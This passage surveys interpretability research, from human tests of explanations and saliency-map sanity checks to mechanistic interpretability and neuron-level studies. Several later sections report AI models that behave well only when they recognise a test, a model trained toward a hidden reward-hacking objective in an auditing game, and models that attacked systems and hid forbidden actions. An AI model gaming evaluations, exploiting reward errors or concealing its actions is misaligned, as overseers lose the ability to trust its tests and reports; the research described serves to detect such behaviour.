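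The team also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added \$350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the mistake less than people who saw a black box. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American prices.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and this time seeing its workings did no harm. The team suspected that the extra numbers on the screen had kept people from noticing the odd layout. They tested this on 800 more people by warning some of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the workings again did worse without the warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when they were warned.

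The participants were lay people doing one task, so doctors seeing a familiar kind of patient might behave differently. The result is also consistent with the asthma story. The researchers designed the three-bathroom trap after reading the model and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms, much as doctors found the asthma rule by reading a list. Transparency helped people examining the model but hindered people using it to judge one case after another. A hospital could apply both findings by having experts study a model before anyone uses it and then showing its users a warning about unusual patients.

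In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) reported that explanations also did not help people with the practical tasks of detecting fraud and matching papers to reviewers.

### Persuasive explanations and sanity checks

Testing explanations on people can also reward the wrong ones. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. If people prefer explanations that suit their habits of thought, developers who select for high ratings may build users' biases into the explanations and make the model less transparent. Suppose a lender's staff believe debt matters most in a loan application. They may give a high rating to an explanation that mentions debt even when the model relied on the applicant's postcode. Herman proposed separating what suits the human mind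 from what describes the model, so that developers can control how much accuracy they give up to make explanations easier to understand. Herman presented the paper at the 2017 NIPS symposium and withdrew it two years later, unhappy with the writing but hoping to publish a longer version.

Forward simulation gives some protection against false explanations, because people who believe one will tend to predict the model's output wrongly, while asking people how satisfied they are with an explanation gives no such protection. Before showing an explanation to anyone, researchers can also run a computational test of whether it depends on the model at all.

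Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed two such checks. The team included Been Kim of WHI and Moritz Hardt of FAT/ML. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, meaning how much the network's score $S$ for a class would change if each pixel of the image $x$ changed slightly:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

For a model with only two inputs, $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. The team tested whether this also holds for large networks. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output end, and redrew the map each time. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorise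 them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradient maps changed in both checks, as did maps from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces a score back to the pixels, produced nearly the same maps however many layers the team randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

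Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value, which made their results harder to judge. A pixel whose value is zero gets no importance whatever the weights are, so the shape of the original picture shows through. The outline of a bird was still visible after the team randomised several layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down. Someone judging by eye could accept such a map from a network that had learned only random labels.

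*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified this result, finding that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the right answer. Failing the check on one dataset is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but not to reject it for every dataset. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new image classifier, and they changed as they should.

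A map can pass the check and still not be useful. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, described one experiment in which saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers and another in which they helped only a little. They thought attractive pictures were part of the problem, because a vivid image can make people feel they understand something whether or not the image is accurate.

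### Distill and feature visualization

This warning also applied to *Distill*, an online journal that specialised in visual explanation. The encyclopedia entry *Distill (journal)* says that Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research established it in March 2017. Its editors-in-chief were Shan Carter, Arvind Satyanarayan and Chris Olah; Olah had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The journal published articles with diagrams that readers could manipulate, and offered \$10,000 prizes for outstanding work in communicating and refining ideas. In an editorial, Distill (2018) described its main service as making unconventional research formats legitimate, which it thought required quality rather than quantity.

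The editors were volunteers, and they spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles. They suspended the journal in July 2021, citing burnout as one reason (Distill, 2021). They had also stopped believing that a journal was the right way to achieve their goal, because open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and a journal did not persuade the others. Their roles also conflicted, since they coached authors whose work they might have to reject, and critics objected when the editors published their own articles.

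*Feature Visualization* (2017) by Olah and colleagues, one of the journal's best-known articles, was about making images that strongly activate a unit inside a network. These images are meant to show what the unit responds to in general, whereas a saliency map explains the network's response to one image.

The researcher chooses a unit and starts with an image of random noise. The program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. The procedure is called gradient ascent. With a penalty for unnatural images, each step is

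$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x \left[ a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t) \right]$$

where $x_t$ is the current image, $a$ the unit's activation, $\eta$ the size of the step, $R$ the penalty and $\lambda$ its strength.

Without such a constraint, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that excites the unit but means nothing to a person. Adding one is called regularisation. The program can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or it can shift and rotate the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns remain. It can also use a second model that has learned what real photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the second model.

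Olah and colleagues constructed images that activate a unit. Searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activate it most would be simpler, but photographs mix the causes of the activation with things that accompany them. If those photographs all show dogs, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. The researchers acknowledged that a single constructed image can also mislead. One seemed to show the top of a dog's head, but when the program produced several varied images, the unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggested that single units may be the wrong parts to study.

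According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the pictures showed an object-recognition network building up from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 *Distill* article, combined such pictures with measures of how much each part of a network contributes to its answer, so a user could see both what a unit responds to and whether it mattered for a particular photograph. In a post of the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the article and released Lucid, a free software library for making the pictures.

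### Testing the pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues applied forward simulation to units inside a network. Participants saw reference images for a unit and chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The references were either images constructed with Olah's method or photographs that activated the unit strongly.

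In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with constructed images and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, and people who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Using units that were supposed to be especially easy to interpret did not narrow the gap between constructed images and photographs.

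However, the task may have favoured photographs. If a unit's reference photographs all show dogs, a participant can pick the new photograph with a dog in it without knowing which part of the dog matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for that knowledge. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit, made two copies and covered a different square of each. Participants had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. If constructed images isolate causes, they should help participants more than photographs do on this test.

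The test, with 323 people recruited online, found no sign of the particular benefit that was meant to justify constructing images. Participants were right 60% of the time without reference images, about 67% with constructed images, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other alternatives. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave the right answer 63% of the time. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the participants. The squares covering part of each image had a fixed size and may have fitted some features badly, so the test could have missed some of what participants understood.

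*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), whose senior authors include Been Kim, examined whether the pictures are faithful to the network. It showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show any image, even the Mona Lisa, while it classifies photographs almost as well as before (68.7% correct instead of 69.1%). A company could in principle use this to mislead a regulator who relied on the pictures.

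They also found a problem in a network that nobody had tampered with. A good visualization of "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. But in about the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization produced activations no more similar to those from cat photographs than photographs of other classes did. The similarity increased only in the later layers.

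Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Feature visualization searches for the input that maximizes a function, but many different functions can have their maximum at the same input. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who knows only the images that produce those two values can guess 0.5 for every other image and never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method based on those two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person knows that the function is a neural network.

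This proof concerns the worst case, and Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance. But the test used photographs with extremely high or low activations, where pictures of extremes should help most. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using visualizations to suggest ideas about a network, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence. They also suggested building networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable, which is close to Rudin's preference for designing interpretability in from the start.

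Other researchers have tried to make human tests easier to compare and easier to replace. *HIVE* provides a common framework for testing different kinds of visual explanation on people, partly because earlier studies had found that explanations could make users trust a system too much. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced computed scores for properties such as how clear a unit's theme is and whether the unit responds to several unrelated things. Its user studies compared the scores with people's judgements, the kind of check Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted before researchers rely on a measure that involves no people.

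## From explaining predictions to reverse-engineering networks for alignment

Feature visualization produces an image for a unit inside a network, and people then have to work out what the image means. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), by WHI co-founder Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, instead starts with a concept people already use, such as stripes, and measures whether a network's answers depend on it. Of the methods WHI's organisers developed, this one is the closest to alignment researchers' later work on the internals of networks.

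### Concepts as directions

When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. To find a direction for "stripes" in that space, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier separates the two sets with a flat boundary, and the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector $v$.

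The next step is to find out whether moving in that direction makes the network more confident that it sees a zebra:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on photograph $x$ and $h$ for the network's zebra score as a function of those activations. In a layer with only two units, if $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the gradient is $(2, -1)$, then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. A small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. The final result is the share of all zebra photographs $X$ for which this happens:

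$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

If $S$ is positive for 80 zebra photographs out of 100, the score is 0.8. The score counts only the signs of $S$, so it doesn't measure how much stripes matter in any one photograph. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a direction, so the team repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

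In widely used image classifiers, the method found that red mattered for fire engines and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks on either concept. To test the method against a known answer, the team trained networks on pictures with captions, some of which were wrong, and then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The concept scores closely matched the results. Fifty online workers who judged the same networks from saliency maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

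A medical expert looked at the scores for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, and the scores showed that it was giving weight to a sign of more advanced disease. The expert said she would like to tell the model to rely on that sign less. Varshney had hoped for this kind of correction, and the scores made it conceivable even for a network far too large for a person to read. But the method tests only concepts that someone has thought to collect examples of, so it would not have revealed the asthma problem unless someone already suspected it.

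### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Chris Olah, whom Kim and colleagues thanked for code, wanted to find out what was in a network without deciding beforehand what to look for. By 2020 he was at OpenAI. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay in *Distill*, made three claims and called them speculative. The first was that networks consist of understandable features, which are directions in a layer's activations and often single neurons. The second was that the weights between features form circuits that people can also understand. The third, for which the essay had only anecdotal evidence, was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

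One of their circuits detects curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations $x_i$ in the layer before it and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$a = \max\left(0, \sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

Neurons in an earlier layer respond to short, simple curves. A later neuron that responds to a longer arc has, at each point along the arc, positive weights on the earlier neurons tuned to a similar orientation and negative weights on those tuned to the opposite one. In a simplified case with five points and weights of +1 and −1, an arc in the right orientation gives the later neuron an input of 5, while the same arc turned around gives −5, so the neuron does not activate.

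The researchers checked this account in several ways. When they rotated a picture, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the one for the next orientation started. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred, and got a good imitation of the original. They still couldn't explain many small weights.

They wanted researchers to judge such work as natural science. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change, and that prediction can turn out wrong. Unlike a user study, this tests whether an account of a circuit is true, which it can be even if it helps no user. But a true statement about a dozen neurons may reveal very little about what the whole model will do.

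Some neurons were also hard to interpret this way. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, and pointed out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. Another neuron detected cars from windows above wheels, but in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They thought this was a cause of polysemantic neurons and named it superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, since the network can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they don't appear together.

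### Why alignment researchers wanted to look inside

Alignment researchers worry about models that, unlike the pneumonia model, might behave differently when someone is testing them. A model that has learned to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, and that can detect when they are testing it, may behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Its test outputs would match those of an aligned model, so LIME, which learns only from outputs, would reveal nothing wrong. A researcher who could read the model's computations might still find the difference.

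In a post about *Zoom In*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger recommended the essay because it made concrete, testable claims that people might build a field on. The following year, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, which Olah had joined, argued explicitly that such work could help with safety. In a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), they pointed out that users and developers were still discovering harmful abilities in large models years after training. They hoped that reverse-engineering could explain such problems and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

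A mild version of the feared case occurred in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. That figure is rough because altering activations can disturb a model in other ways, but Anthropic could no longer rely on the 0%. Lindsey's team removed a concept's influence with the same kind of vector that Kim had used to measure the influence of stripes.

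### The name "mechanistic interpretability"

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah and the series of articles that began with "Zoom In". The credits of "Zoom In" describe his attempts since 2018 to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah has confirmed more than once that he chose the term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly distrusted. They did so partly because of sanity checks that Kim, a founder of WHI, had helped to develop.

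At Anthropic, Olah's group moved from images to language models and compared its work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. One well-known result concerned induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", they identify what followed an earlier "A" and predict "B".

The term has since spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use. The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms among a network's internal parts, while a broader technical meaning covers any study of a network's internals. People also use the term for any work a particular community produces, or for interpretability research in general. The broader technical meaning would include Kim's concept vectors, even though she and her colleagues released them more than two years before "Zoom In", but it would exclude LIME.

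### Two fields or one

On one view, the two fields share only the word "interpretability". WHI papers typically dealt with a model that predicts one thing, such as a patient's risk, for a professional who has to decide what to do. Mechanistic researchers study large networks with no single task, and their readers are mostly other researchers and the developers who test models before release. They also worry about a different failure, a model that behaves well only in tests. A doctor who saw the asthma rule could recognise the mistake, but such a model can produce a record with no visible mistake. None of the papers at WHI 2017 examined the units inside a network, which fits this view.

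The other view is based on the people and methods that carried over. Martin Wattenberg was an invited speaker at WHI in 2018, co-wrote the paper on concept vectors and commented on "Zoom In". He also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey led by Lee Sharkey. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped run the Reliable Machine Learning workshop on the day of the first WHI, now publishes on circuits in language models. Mechanistic researchers use linear classifiers on activations, as Kim did. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that they have also adopted gradient-based attribution, a family of methods that the name "mechanistic interpretability" was meant to exclude.

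Some mistakes also carried over into newer interpretability research. Researchers who studied language models before 2020 often trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect grammatical information in a network's activations. Many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saliency maps failed in a similar way when they looked the same after Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer methods have the same weakness as probes unless researchers also intervene in the network to check what causes what.

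In a 2023 series of posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Stephen Casper of MIT argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety had isolated themselves from related work and renamed problems that others already studied. Polysemantic neurons, for example, resembled what other researchers called entangled representations. He also criticised the reliance on toy problems and hand-picked examples, and wanted researchers to judge methods by whether they help engineers with practical tasks. Language researchers voiced similar complaints when mechanistic work began to appear at academic conferences. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), defenders replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave.

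The evidence for Casper's example is mixed. "Zoom In" had acknowledged that polysemantic neurons were essentially the problem studied in research on disentangling, but set that research aside because it tended to focus on known features in generative models. Casper's complaint is stronger for language models, where Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the newer field as a direct continuation of an older one, though they call its approach new within computer vision, where saliency maps had dominated. The older field had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, which began in 2018, so their argument for continuity is mostly about that community and only indirectly about WHI. Casper is now a co-author of the *Open Problems* survey, along with many of the people he criticised.

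### Neuron descriptions and an auditing game

Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation are useful for comparing newer tests, although they did not design them for reverse-engineered networks. In 2023, OpenAI researchers, including Nick Cammarata, automated something like forward simulation. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each word of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations for four words are 0, 0, 9 and 0, predictions of 0, 0, 8 and 1 score 0.99.

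Most descriptions scored poorly. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the team's most generous measure. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple role or that GPT-4 described it badly. A high score shows that a language model can use the description, but a person might not be able to. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the language model is a stand-in for a human reader, and researchers still need to check it against people.

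Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was closer to a test on the real task. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the reward model, which scores answers during training. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the language model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

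The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking activations into simpler features, but they also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. With four teams, the result is also closer to a case study than a measurement. The researchers knew there was an objective to find because they had planted it. Even so, the game tested what alignment researchers want from interpretability, with people who might do such an audit in practice. The auditors had to discover a model's objective, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had tested whether an explanation helps a person judge a price.

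### The turn to practical tests

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, and most of the amounts $f_i$ are zero for any given input. The method was a response to polysemantic neurons. Anthropic (2023) had concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and researchers hoped the dictionary would supply better units.

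Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on these dictionaries. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had made significant tactical errors. They had judged a dictionary by how accurately it reproduced the activations and how few features it needed, without knowing what a given error meant for anyone using it. Doshi-Velez and Kim had warned against relying on this kind of unchecked proxy. The team learned much more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

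The team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now uses "proxy tasks", objective tests that should reflect progress towards safety. Commenters disagreed about whether this was wise. One objected that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact will miss important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Another, long sceptical of the field, thought the outcome was foreseeable. Nanda and colleagues did not claim the more ambitious work was useless, and they still found the dictionaries useful for making unexpected discoveries.

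Nanda had also joined Kim and others earlier in 2025 to propose "agentic interpretability", in which a language model explains itself in conversation and adapts to what the user already understands. The idea suits the readers WHI had in mind, such as doctors, who could ask follow-up questions. Its proponents acknowledged that it is less suitable for high-stakes safety problems with models that might deceive, because the explanation depends on the model's cooperation. The proposal brought together leading researchers from both fields, but their concerns still differed.

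### The return to single neurons

By late 2026 several groups doubted that neurons were as unreadable as researchers had assumed. In January, Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons were as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoders. In October Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and Olah had misinterpreted the car circuit in "Zoom In", because no later part of the network reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car. He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data but with an improved architecture, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

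Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. He thought many neurons that seemed to mix several ideas responded to extensions of a single idea. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He warned that the percentage depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing.

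*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's neuron descriptions on another Qwen model. A judge model used the descriptions to distinguish texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, values simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This second test is more demanding than OpenAI's correlation score because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron.

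In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron activates for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so it appears to have two unrelated functions if judged only by what activates it, but in both cases it adds the name "John".

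Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. Lipton's decomposability requires each part of a model to have its own meaning, and whether the John neuron meets that requirement depends on which end one examines. In August, other Anthropic researchers still described neurons as polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) added that a network might not be readable even if its parts were perfectly readable, because some large weights connect parts that never act together and so suggest functions that don't exist.

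Neurons that are readable only on ordinary text are also of limited use for alignment. testingthewaters, replying to Goodfire, recalled that the original purpose was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that holds for common inputs may miss what a neuron does in a rare one. However, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

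Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities much as DeepMind's did. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work likely to affect safety within 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only the written reasoning may miss misbehaviour. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team is now working on monitoring models' internal activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.
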